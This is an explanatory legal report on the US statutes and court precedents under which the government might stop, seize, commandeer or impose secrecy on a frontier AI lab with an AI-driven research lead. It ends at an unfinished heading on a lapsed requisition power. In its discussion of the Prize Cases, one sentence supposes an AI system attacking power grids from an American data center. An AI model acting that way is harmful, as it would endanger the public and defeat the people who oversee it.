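# US legal authorities for seizing or directing a frontier AI lab in an emergency

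## What the government might demand of an AI lab, and what law it would need

In an emergency, the US government could try to use its legal powers over private companies on an artificial intelligence (AI) company. Congress wrote most of these powers for other purposes, such as filling military orders, freezing foreign property, controlling exports and keeping nuclear information secret, and most are decades older than the technology. How far they extend matters most for frontier AI labs, the few companies that develop the most capable AI models. The leading American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

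Frontier AI labs developed in the private sector. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a paper on the AI industry, contrasts them with nuclear technology, which began as a wartime government program and which private firms may handle only under strict regulation. The paper still predicts that the government will assert control over AI's strategic uses, though without owning the underlying mathematics. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, describes some forms this could take: the government could nationalize domestic developers, build its own AI project or enter a public-private partnership. The agenda lists the legal pathways to such a project among the questions that still need research.

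### AI that speeds up AI research

People worry most about a lab gaining a takeoff lead, an advantage from using its AI to speed up its AI research faster than rivals can follow. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable, but that Anthropic is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. The company told investors much the same in the prospectus for its stock offering, warning that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

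The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks in the late summer and fall of 2026 with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other labs' models. According to an Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also understood that AI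 could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training.

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so a doubling of this kind does not by itself establish a takeoff lead. If the other labs have sped up equally, none has pulled ahead. But officials might still feel pressed for time, because a lab that moves twice as fast as its rivals adds a month to its lead every month, even without further acceleration.

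The government might also learn of such a lead late. The analyst Peter Wildeford points out, in a comment reproduced in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that the labs hold unreleased models stronger than the ones they sell. METR saw the internal data because Anthropic invited it in. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full findings.

### What a lab's lead consists of

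Officials who know about a lab's lead and want to take it away or control it would be dealing with several different assets, some of which belong to others.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* notes that weights, unlike nuclear capability, can spread around the world within hours. A government that obtains a copy deprives the lab only of exclusivity, because the lab keeps its own copy and can go on working.

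The training code and research methods produced the weights and will produce the next, better set. They include the software, the recipes for preparing data, and the record of which experiments failed. Information about them can help competitors even without the weights. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contained no weights, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing the purpose as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

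If the government took a lab's weights without its methods, it would have only a snapshot of the lab's work, and the faster the lab moved, the sooner that snapshot would be out of date. But if the model is a capable AI researcher, the government might use it, given enough computing power, to work out the missing methods. For a lab with a real takeoff lead, the weights therefore probably account for more of that lead than they would at an ordinary software company.

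The computing power an AI lab uses often belongs to someone else. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Earlier that year, the investor site inter.capital listed agreements covering Amazon's chips, Google's chips and the Nvidia-based Colossus cluster. An order to a data center's owner could halt a lab's training even if the lab refused to cooperate. But officials who had seized a lab's weights and code would still need a large cluster to use them on, and engineers to adapt the software if the chips were of a different kind.

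A lab's engineers are the hardest part for the government to take. They know which of the lab's many recorded results mattered, and American courts do not force employees to keep working for an employer. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro 2026) lists engineers leaving among the likely complications of a government takeover.

Porcaro's essay is about a different target, the shares that carry control of the company. At Anthropic, very few shares carry that control. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust elects a majority of the board through a special class of stock, and a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Neither class has any claim on the profits. Porcaro argues that a government that seized both would effectively control Anthropic, though the approach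 would be fairly novel and a court might be skeptical. Even after a successful seizure, the new board could order the weights copied and the methods written down, but the company would still be renting most of its computers, and its researchers could still resign.

### The example lab and the four demands

Whether a given statute applies often turns on dull facts about a company, so it helps to fix them. Take a hypothetical American company, the example lab:

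- Its best model is unreleased and does most of the lab's AI research.
- The weights are in data centers that belong to a cloud provider.
- Some of its shareholders are foreign, and so are some of its staff.
- It has filed no patent application on its key methods, which it protects as trade secrets.
- Its managers have received a government request and refused it.

Each of these facts bears on at least one statute. The shareholders matter because sanctions law depends on a foreign interest in property. Export law can treat showing source code to a foreign employee in California as an export. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut foreign nationals off from two of its models, the order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. The missing patent application matters because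 one of the government's secrecy powers covers inventions in patent applications.

The government could ask four things of this lab.

- Stop: cease training new models, or cease releasing them.
- Hand over: deliver the weights and code.
- Serve: do work to the government's order, for instance by running the model on military problems ahead of other customers.
- Keep secret: withhold the methods from everyone else, including rivals, foreign staff and the readers of scientific papers.

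Each demand would affect a takeoff lead differently. A ban on release hurts the lab's revenue but doesn't stop the internal research that extends its lead. A ban on training restricts the lab much more, although its existing model could still write code and plan experiments to run once the ban ends. Requiring the lab to hand over its weights gives the government a share in the lead without slowing its growth. Requiring secrecy preserves the lead, which would suit officials who mainly fear that China will catch up. Officials who fear the technology itself would want the lab to stop and would have little reason to demand its services.

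The managers could plausibly refuse, at least if the demand were to stop. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the AI industry to slow down, but Mowshowitz finds nothing in the filing to suggest that Anthropic is willing to slow down alone. A manager with those views could sincerely support a pause for the whole industry and still fight an order that applied to only one company.

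### Where the President's power comes from

A government request is not legally binding on its own. To order a lab to comply, the President needs authority from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The Supreme Court applied that rule in 1952, when it struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the case ranked claims of presidential power by whether Congress had approved, kept silent or objected. Porcaro notes that if a President seized a company unilaterally, its shareholders might argue that the seizure needed approval from Congress.

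Declaring a national emergency activates only specific powers that Congress has already written into statutes. It does not create a general power to do what the emergency seems to require, though people often assume it does. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs this process, and the clearest guide to it is *Emergency Statutes That Do Not Expressly Require a National Emergency Declaration* (2016), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law.

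The President must first declare the emergency, send the declaration to Congress and publish it in the Federal Register. Under section 1631 of title 50, nobody may use an emergency power until the President also "specifies the provisions of law" that officials will act under, either in the declaration or in an executive order. Agencies must then keep an index of the significant orders they issue and send those orders to Congress, and the President must report what the emergency powers cost. The emergency ends on its first anniversary unless the President gives notice that it continues. The President can end it sooner. Congress can too, but only by a joint resolution, which the President can veto. When the emergency ends, the powers that depended on it generally end too.

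The 2016 opinion settled a disagreement about which statutes these rules cover. Some laws apply in a national emergency "declared by the President." Others refer only to a "national emergency," without mentioning a declaration. The Office had advised in 1978 that a law of the second kind still needed a declaration, and in 1982 that a section of the Defense Production Act did not. In 2016 it concluded that both kinds need one, unless Congress has exempted the statute. A President who wanted to use such a law on the example lab would therefore have to declare an emergency publicly, which could be awkward if the aim was to keep the lab's lead secret.

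Many of the powers that an emergency declaration activates are modest. The opinion's examples include calling up military reservists, recalling retired Coast Guard officers and suspending a wage law for federal construction. None of these would give the government a lab's model weights. Some of the strongest powers over industry require no emergency declaration, including the Defense Production Act's main power to put the government's orders ahead of those of other customers. For the example lab, the useful questions in any emergency are therefore which statute the President has named and whether its wording covers what the lab has.

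An emergency also does not suspend the Constitution. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* notes one exception, the clause on habeas corpus, which protects people from unlawful detention, and adds that courts can review disputes over emergency powers. Even in a crisis, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay the example lab just compensation for any property it took.

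### Comply, refuse or sue

A lab that receives a formal order can comply, refuse, or challenge it in court before the government tries to enforce it. A lab that refuses risks the statute's penalties, which range from fines to prison for the people responsible. The government may then have to go to court to enforce the order, and the lab can argue there that the order was unlawful.

Suing over an order does not normally suspend it. To suspend it, the lab needs a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks or compels conduct while the lawsuit is pending. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the party seeking one must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. Harm is irreparable,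 roughly, if a later award of money would not make up for it. If a preliminary injunction would take too long, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days or hours, which lasts until the parties can argue properly. The losing side can appeal a preliminary injunction immediately, and the appeals court can put the injunction on hold.

*Winter* itself is discouraging for anyone challenging a national security measure in court. Environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training off California, to protect whales. The Court set aside the limits that the Navy had challenged, holding that the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed the harm to the groups' interests, even if that harm was irreparable. Government lawyers defending an order to an AI lab would surely cite the case.

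Whether a court would block an order while the case goes on would depend a good deal on what the order demands. The lab's case for irreparable harm is strongest against an order to hand over weights, because a judge who rules for the lab a year later can order the government to delete its copies but cannot make officials forget what they learned from them. The same reasoning helps the government when the order requires secrecy. If a court lifts the order and the methods get out, no later ruling can make them secret again, so a cautious judge may leave the order in place until the case is decided. If the government orders the lab to serve it and pays for the work, the dispute is closer to an ordinary commercial one, which money can usually settle. The result is harder to predict for an order to stop. The lab would lose time against its rivals, a harm that is difficult to value in money, but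 the government would answer that the country needs that time.

Courts can take a long time to reach a final ruling. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began in February 2026, after the company refused to allow its models to be used for any lawful purpose. A district court largely sided with the company in August. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and by late October, Nolan reports, the company was asking the full appeals court to rehear the case. Eight months had passed without a final ruling. In that time, a lab moving at twice its rivals' speed would have added eight months to its lead if the courts had let it keep working, but nothing if it had been under an order to stop.

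## The 1952 steel seizure and action without a statute

If no statute covers what the government wants from a lab, the President can still claim that the Constitution itself grants the power. The leading case on such claims is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against President Harry Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills. The ruling is narrower than the flat prohibition people often remember, and some of the justices who voted against Truman left open the possibility that a President could act without a statute in a worse emergency.

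### The wage dispute and the seizure

In 1951 the United States was fighting in Korea, and the government was controlling wages and prices to hold down inflation. The steelworkers' contract was due to expire on December 31, and their union wanted a raise. The companies would not agree to one unless the government let them charge more for steel. Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, which recommended raises averaging about 13 cents an hour for 1952. The union accepted this as a basis for settlement, but the companies insisted on raising prices by $12 a ton. In a broadcast transcribed by the Truman Library (1952), Truman called the demand outrageous. By his figures, the companies were already making $19.50 a ton, and the board's whole package would cost them $4 or $5 a ton. On April 4, 1952, the union announced a strike to begin at 12:01 a.m. on April 9.

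Truman signed the seizure order about two hours before that deadline. *Executive Order 10340* (Truman Library, 1952) names no particular statute. Truman relied on the Constitution and laws in general and on his position as commander in chief. He directed the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of the plants of dozens of companies listed in the order and keep them running.

The seizure changed very little at the mills. Sawyer called on the companies' presidents to serve as operating managers for the United States under his regulations. Unless he directed otherwise, the companies kept collecting and spending money in their own names and could still pay dividends. The government gained the power to set pay and working conditions. The union called off its strike at once, although Sawyer said he had no intention of raising wages.

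A seizure of this kind is easy to run when managers and workers are willing to keep doing their jobs. The steel companies wanted to make steel and disagreed only about the terms. The example lab's managers have refused the demand itself, so the government would probably have to replace them, and the engineers might resign. The order would also have to list the cloud provider that holds the weights.

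### Fifty-five days

The companies' lawyers went to a judge within 27 minutes of the end of Truman's speech. A judge refused them a temporary restraining order the next day. The case then went to another district judge, David Pine, who ruled on April 29 that the seizure was illegal and issued a preliminary injunction on April 30. The steelworkers walked out. The court of appeals voted 5 to 4 on April 30 to put the injunction on hold, so the government kept the mills, and the union went back to work at Truman's request. The Supreme Court took the case on May 3, before the appeals court decided it, and ruled 6 to 3 against the government on June 2.

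The final ruling came 55 days after the seizure, which is very fast for an American court case, but the government had possession of the steel mills for practically all of that time. The Supreme Court ruled 21 days after oral argument began. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the challenge to President Trump's emergency tariffs, the Court again took the case before the appeals court had decided it, but ruled 107 days after argument.

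The effect of a 55-day order on an AI lab would depend on what the order required. If the government seized the lab, government technicians could copy the weights early and spend the remaining weeks running the model and reading the records of past experiments. The steel companies got back mills worth about what they had been in April, but a lab could not regain exclusive access to its weights and research.

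A lab ordered to stop would lose the 55 days of work. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, that is roughly as much progress as used to take 110 days.

A judge could reduce the damage with an interim order like the one in the steel case. When the Supreme Court agreed to hear that case, it barred any material change in the workers' pay and conditions until it ruled. The order unintentionally undid a tentative deal that union and company leaders had reached at the White House that same day. The executives backed out once they knew the government could no longer impose terms on them. In a dispute over a lab, a court could let officials keep the weights under seal but forbid them to copy or run the model. That would keep the lab's secrets reasonably safe, but officials who had seized the model to use it could not do so before the court ruled.

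The government returned the mills on the afternoon of June 2, and the union struck within hours. Truman reported on the dispute to a joint session of Congress on June 10. Both houses passed resolutions urging him to use the existing labor law but did not enact a new one. The strike lasted 53 days and ended on essentially the terms the union had proposed months earlier.

The strike did real damage, though more slowly than Truman had predicted. He had told the country that a shutdown would immediately stop production of shells and bombs for Korea. By June 17, about two weeks into the strike, factories making tanks and mortar shells had closed or shortened their shifts, and the Army shut its largest shell plant on July 22. One estimate put the lost output at $4 billion. The emergency was genuine, but Congress had some weeks in which to act. A court hearing a claim about an AI emergency would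 probably ask how long the country could wait before the harm arrived.

### Why Truman did not use a statute

Truman had several statutes to choose from, and he explained publicly why he rejected the best known, the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947. This labor law let a President seek an injunction postponing a dangerous strike for 80 days, but only after a board of inquiry had reported. Truman expected that to take a week or two, with the mills shut in the meantime. He also pointed out that the union had already voluntarily postponed its strike for 99 days.

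The other statutes dealt with property. The Defense Production Act of 1950 let the government condemn real estate, which meant acquiring it through a court proceeding and paying for it. In their brief to the Supreme Court, government lawyers called the act's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act let the President seize a plant that failed to fill a government order, but the government had placed no such orders with the mills.

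The administration could have removed the last obstacle. On June 12, ten days after losing in court, officials began ordering steel directly so that section 18 would apply. By mid-July, newspapers expected a second seizure, this time under the statute, and the threat helped bring the companies back to negotiations. An administration that expected trouble with an AI lab could place its orders in advance if it thought section 18 covered what the lab produces.

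### How the justices reasoned

Justice Hugo Black wrote the opinion of the Court. The government did not claim that a statute authorized the seizure, so Truman's power had to come from the Constitution. Black did not think that commanding the armed forces included taking private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production. He also did not think Truman could rely on the duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, because there was no law to execute. Truman had made his own policy and ordered officials to carry it out. Black considered this lawmaking, which the Constitution assigns to Congress.

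Black also explained why the companies could get an injunction instead of money. The government had argued that if the seizure was illegal, the owners could sue for compensation later. The Court doubted this, because earlier cases suggested that owners might not recover when officials took their property without authority. It also said that the harm to a company from the government running its business would be hard to measure. A lab could make both arguments, and the second would be stronger than it was for the steel mills.

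Justice Felix Frankfurter joined Black's opinion but relied mainly on what Congress had done. He counted at least 16 statutes since 1916 that allowed the government to seize production, transport, communications or storage facilities, all with limits and safeguards. In 1947, while writing the Taft-Hartley Act, Congress considered adding a seizure power for national emergencies and decided against it. The House rejected one such amendment by more than three to one. Frankfurter considered this equivalent to a written prohibition. He accepted that a long and unbroken practice by Presidents, known to Congress and never questioned, can help to define presidential power. But he found only three comparable seizures, all in the second half of 1941, and did not think they were enough.

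Justice Robert Jackson's opinion is the one that later courts have used most. He sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. The President acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. Presidential power is then at its greatest, and a challenger has a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight," in which the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
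3. The President acts against the express or implied will of Congress. Power is then at its "lowest ebb," and the President wins only if the Constitution puts the subject beyond the control of Congress.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had provided three ways of dealing with such situations and Truman had used none of them.

The case was awkward for Jackson because, as Attorney General in 1941, he had defended President Roosevelt's seizure of an aircraft plant in California. Chief Justice Fred Vinson quoted that defense in his dissent. Jackson answered that the plant had been under direct contract to the government, that it contained government property, and that its owners had all but consented. In any case, he said, he would not let his earlier work as an advocate bind him as a judge.

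Justice Tom Clark agreed with the result but not with Black's reasoning. He relied on *Little v. Barreme*, an 1804 case from an undeclared naval conflict with France. Congress had authorized the seizure of American ships sailing to French ports. The President's instructions also covered ships sailing from those ports, and the Court held that the instructions did not legally protect a naval officer who followed them. Clark concluded that a President must follow any procedure Congress has laid down for a crisis. If Congress has laid down none, he thought, the President's power depends on how grave the situation is.

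Vinson, dissenting with two other justices, thought the majority had overlooked the facts. He argued that nobody had contradicted officials' sworn statements that a shutdown would endanger the troops, and that no statute prohibited the seizure. Truman had reported to Congress the next morning and promised to accept its decision, so in Vinson's view he was only preserving the status quo until Congress could act. Vinson listed earlier examples of presidential action, including Lincoln's seizure of railroads and telegraph lines, and complained that the majority had reduced the President to a messenger boy.

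The justices were more divided over presidential power than the 6 to 3 vote suggests. Four of the nine, Clark and the three dissenters, believed that a President has some independent power in a grave emergency that Congress has not provided for. Justice Harold Burton said that the Court was not deciding what a President could do about an imminent invasion or threatened attack. Frankfurter left open whether a President could order a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. Lawyers for a future President would quote all of these passages.

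### Whether an AI emergency would be different

A President who seized the example lab without a statute might argue that the danger was far greater and more sudden than a steel strike. The argument has some force. Frankfurter thought Congress could safely withhold seizure power partly because industrial shutdowns come with plenty of warning. A lab's lead might grow for months before anyone outside knew about it, and by then it might be hard to reverse. The President might also have classified information that Congress had not seen.

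But a lead that grows over months also leaves time to brief Congress, in secret if necessary. The facts would be easier to dispute than in 1952, when the steel companies did not contest the evidence that a shutdown would be dangerous. An AI lab would have most of the evidence and a strong incentive to contest the government's reading of it. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could only estimate the company's speedup within a wide range. Judges usually defer to the President on national security, but they would have more factual disputes to weigh.

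The oldest precedent for acting before Congress does is the *Prize Cases* of 1863. Lincoln had proclaimed a blockade of Southern ports in April 1861, while Congress was out of session, and the Navy had captured merchant ships under it. The Supreme Court upheld the blockade by 5 to 4. The majority reasoned that a President cannot start a war but must respond to one that others have started, without waiting for Congress. Congress approved Lincoln's measures in the summer of 1861, which is why Clark listed the case in 1952 as an example of ratification after the fact.

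Applying this precedent to a company that is merely ahead of its competitors is a stretch, because the company has not attacked anyone. The precedent would fit better if a foreign state were stealing the weights, or if an AI system were attacking power grids from an American data center. Few judges would stop a President from having that data center switched off. In *United States v. Russell* (1872), which Vinson cited, the Court accepted that the Army could take private steamboats in a wartime emergency, provided the emergency was real and the owner received full compensation. Neither case would obviously let the government keep the lab's model once the attack was over.

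A President's lawyers might do better to rely on Frankfurter's reservation and write an order that expires after 30 days unless Congress extends it. Such an order would suit a pause in training, which would end when the order did, better than a seizure of model weights. If officials could copy the weights on the first day, they could still have them after the order expired.

Jackson distrusted arguments from necessity. He suspected that the framers of the Constitution had left out a general emergency power because they thought such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies." His main example was Germany's Weimar Republic, whose president could suspend basic rights without parliament's consent. German governments used that power on more than 250 occasions in 13 years, until Hitler had the rights suspended permanently. Britain's Parliament also gave ministers enormous powers in both world wars,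 but it could take them back. Jackson concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only if someone other than the executive controls them.

This worry seems stronger for a frontier lab than for a steel mill. A President who seized a lab with a real takeoff lead might gain control of the most capable AI system in the world, and that prospect is a strong temptation to claim an emergency. Jackson did not think that courts could solve the problem alone. He warned that only Congress could keep its power from slipping away, by acting in time. His argument is weaker if Congress is slow to legislate on AI and the danger turns out to be real.

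### How later courts have applied the steel case

The case most helpful to a President is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). Iran had held Americans from the US embassy in Tehran hostage for more than a year. To free them, the United States agreed to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. It also agreed to release Iranian assets that American creditors had tied up. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, was suing Iran for about $3.4 million and challenged the arrangement.

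The Supreme Court found that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act clearly authorized the President to release the assets. It found no statute that authorized him to suspend the lawsuits, but upheld the suspension because Congress had passed related laws giving Presidents wide discretion in such crises and had long accepted that Presidents settle claims with foreign countries. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the Court, treated Jackson's categories as points along a spectrum. A President could therefore win without a statute if Congress had approved of similar actions and had not objected to the one in question.

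Government lawyers could argue that Congress has likewise shown its approval of broad emergency powers over industry, in the Defense Production Act and elsewhere. But Presidents had been settling foreign claims since the early years of the republic, and they have no such history of taking over software companies. The laws that allow the government to take industrial property also come with conditions, and Frankfurter read conditions of that kind as limits on the President. Rehnquist also stressed that the decision was narrow.

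The Court has since read the hostage precedent narrowly. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), President George W. Bush wanted state courts to follow a ruling of the International Court of Justice. The Court confined that precedent to the settlement of legal claims, and placed his claim of authority in Jackson's third category to the extent that it rested on the treaties involved. A President won in the third category in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), over a statute on how passports should describe Jerusalem, because the power to recognize foreign governments belongs to the President alone. It is hard to see how control of an American company's property could belong to the President alone.

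Jackson's opinion came up again in the 2026 tariff case, in which the Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that Congress deliberately gives Presidents broad discretion in foreign affairs, so courts should not insist on especially clear authorization there. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, finds support for this view in Jackson's remark about the "unwisdom" of requiring Congress to set narrow standards. Jackson was quoting, in a footnote, an earlier case about a President acting under a statute, and he added that the earlier Court had not suggested that a President could act contrary to one. The passage would do little for a President with no statute to rely on, but it would help one who had a vaguely worded law and could persuade a court that a lab in California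 was a matter of foreign affairs.

### Where the example lab falls

The same lab could fall into any of Jackson's categories, depending on which of the four demands the government made and how.

An order making a lab serve the government is the most likely to fall in Justice Jackson's first category, action authorized by Congress, because the President could use the Defense Production Act. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use that act to make Anthropic provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), law professor Alan Rozenshtein concludes that the legality depends on exactly what the government demands, and that the act's ambiguities help both sides. If the demand went beyond what the act allows, the order would fall outside the first category. It might even fall in the third, action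 against the will of Congress, because a court could read the act's limits as a refusal to allow anything more.

Ordering a lab to hand over its model weights without a statute looks most like the steel seizure. Congress has provided for taking over plants in section 18, and it has let a separate power to requisition property lapse. A President who acted despite both would probably be in Jackson's third category. Unlike Truman, the government could argue that the 1947 vote Frankfurter emphasized was about strikes, and that the lab's refusal is not a labor dispute. That would weaken the lab's case but not defeat it, since Jackson also relied on the statutes about property.

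An order to stop training is the best candidate for the second category, assuming no existing statute authorizes or forbids it. The President would still need some constitutional power to issue it, and a court following Black would probably find none. If Congress created a procedure for halting dangerous training, a President who skipped it would be in the third category, where the President's position is weaker. A clear vote to reject such a power would have much the same effect, especially if Congress passed other AI legislation at the same time, as it did in 1947 when it passed labor legislation but rejected a seizure power. A bill that died in committee would count for much less.

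Secrecy is harder to classify. Congress has written secrecy rules for inventions in patent applications, for nuclear information and for exports. The example lab has filed no application, so the government might argue that Congress overlooked unpatented AI methods and left the matter open. The lab would cite *Little v. Barreme* and argue that Congress, by covering some inventions, chose to leave the others alone. If the lab's methods were outside all three sets of rules, a court could rule for either side, and it would also have to consider the lab's freedom of speech.

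A declared war would strengthen the government's case whatever it demanded of the lab. Frankfurter did not count six of Roosevelt's seizures as precedents because Congress had already declared war, and the government's lawyers in 1952 did not claim the powers that come with such a declaration. A lab would also look more like the 1941 aircraft plant if it worked under a government contract, had government equipment on its premises, or had managers who quietly welcomed the seizure, although in that last case there would probably be no lawsuit.

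Congress's control of spending could also settle the question. Justice William Douglas argued in the steel case that only the branch that can pay for a seizure can authorize one, and the Constitution gives that power to Congress. In April 1952 senators were considering amendments to keep Truman from spending appropriated funds on running the mills. Truman opposed them in an April 21 letter to the Senate, now held by the Truman Library. The mills brought in money by selling steel, but the government would have to pay for an enormous amount of computing to keep a seized lab running, and it would owe the owners compensation as well. A President would probably have to ask Congress for funds within months. If Congress knowingly paid for the takeover, the government could argue that it had ratified the seizure, as it once ratified Lincoln's measures. If Congress passed a law forbidding the spending,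 the seizure would be in the third category.

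## Statutes for taking over a plant, and the price of doing so

Congress has passed several statutes that let a President take possession of private industrial property, though Truman did not rely on one when he seized the steel mills. At least four are still in force. They were passed between 1916 and 1948, and their wording refers to factories, mines, ships and telephone lines. To use one on an AI lab, government lawyers would have to persuade a court that a data center or a file of model weights fits that wording. The government would also have to pay for what it took, and buying a company as valuable as Anthropic would cost more than a year's US defense budget.

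### Placing an order and seizing the plant

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 is the only one of the four that requires neither a war nor a declared emergency. It is now section 3816 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, and it works in five steps:

1. Order. The President decides that national security requires prompt delivery of "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy program. An agency then orders them from anyone operating a "plant, mine, or other facility" that makes such things or could readily switch to making them. The agency has to tell the recipient that the order comes under this section.
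2. Refusal. The recipient must put the order ahead of other customers' orders as the President directs, and fill it on time. The power to seize arises if the recipient fails to do so, or delivers the wrong kind, quality or quantity. Failing to agree on a price is no excuse, because the parties can settle the price later.
3. Possession. The President can take "immediate possession" of any plant, mine or other facility of the company that refused.
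4. Operation. A government agency runs the facility to produce what the government needs. Labor and safety laws still protect the employees.
5. Payment. The government owes fair compensation for any goods delivered, and rent for any facility it occupies.

Managers who willfully refuse an order commit a felony, with up to three years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000.

If an order requires payments of more than $25 million, the President must notify the Armed Services Committees of both houses in writing and then wait 60 days of continuous session. Recesses of more than three days do not count, so the wait can be much longer than 60 calendar days. Congress also gave each house the power to block the order during that time. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one house cannot veto executive action on its own, so that power is probably void, but the notice and waiting requirements may well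 survive.

The example lab's best model is worth far more than $25 million, so the lab would normally get at least two months' warning, enough time to sue and to keep extending its lead. Officials could try to avoid this delay by ordering one copy of the weights for $20 million and leaving the lab to sue for the rest of its value. But a judge might see so low a price as an attempt to get around Congress.

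It is uncertain whether weights are "articles or materials." In 2015 a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a tariff law meant physical things and did not include digital data sent over the internet. The government could respond by ordering hard drives with the weights already on them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that, under the Defense Production Act's rule against hoarding, advanced chips might count as scarce materials but weights do not, because anyone holding them can copy them at will. That reasoning seems weaker for a lab that never releases a copy, since the lab then controls how scarce its weights are. But the question of whether a file is a "material" would also come up under section 18.

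The section also does not mention services. An order to run the model on military problems is an order for a service, and the government would do better to use the Defense Production Act for that.

The location of the weights causes another difficulty. Section 18 allows the government to seize a facility "of such person," meaning the company that refused the order, but the example lab's weights are in a cloud provider's data centers. The government could argue that a facility the lab rents and operates counts as the lab's. If it placed the order with the cloud provider instead, the provider might comply, and the government would then have no ground for a seizure. Officials might get further by seizing the lab's own offices, where employees have the credentials to reach the weights.

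Even if a court accepted all of this, section 18 would help with only some of the four demands, because its purpose is production. A government that seized a data center to switch it off would not be operating it "for the production of such articles or materials," and the section does not let officials forbid a lab from publishing its methods.

### Powers that depend on war or a proclamation

Section 4882 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code gives the President more power in time of war "or when war is imminent." The government can again take possession of a plant if its owner refuses an order, but without the $25 million limit or the wait. The plant must make arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces," or be one that a department head believes could readily be converted to make them. The owner gets a fair rent.

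"Necessary supplies" is broader than "articles or materials," and federal procurement rules have long defined supplies as all property except land. "Manufacture" is harder to apply, because a judge might not think that a data center manufactures anything, even though training a model turns raw data into a product. The President would also have to show that war was imminent. A rival country's AI program might support that claim if troops were also moving, but an American company's large lead over its competitors alone would not.

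A 1917 law, section 82 of the same title of the U.S. Code as section 18, has attracted much less attention, but its wording may fit a data center best. In time of war, it lets the President "requisition and take over" any factory, even if the owner has no government contract and has not refused anything. Congress defined "factory" to include a building used for "manufacture, assembling, construction, or any process," which plausibly covers computation.

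The lab would argue that Congress meant factories that build ships and war material, the subject of the rest of section 82. That argument would be weaker if the lab's model designed or flew military drones, because "ship" in this law includes every form of aircraft. The power is also limited to "time of war." Congress last declared war in 1942, and a court would have to decide whether an undeclared conflict was enough.

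In a 1991 executive order, President George H. W. Bush delegated the power to place orders under these laws to cabinet secretaries but kept the power to take property. As long as that executive order is in effect, only the President can seize a plant under these laws.

The fourth law is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, printed as section 606 of the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*. It has separate rules for radio and for wires:

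- For radio stations, the President must proclaim a war, a threat of war, a "state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency," or a need to preserve US neutrality.
- For wire communication, only a war or threat of war will do. The power ends six months after the war or threat does, or sooner if Congress chooses.

In both cases the President can close a station, remove its equipment, or let a government department use and control it. Section 706 is therefore the only one of the four statutes that plainly covers a shutdown, which is the power officials would want if they demanded that a lab stop. However, the trigger that is easier to meet covers radio, and AI labs depend on wired connections.

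It is debatable whether a data center is a "facility or station for wire communication." The Communications Act defines wire communication broadly enough to include equipment incidental to sending signals, and a data center sends and receives a great deal of data over fiber-optic cable. But its main function is computing. A court would probably be more willing to let the government close the cables than the data center itself. Closing the cables would cut off the lab's customers and most of its staff, but might not halt a training run inside the building.

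### The requisition power that lapsed

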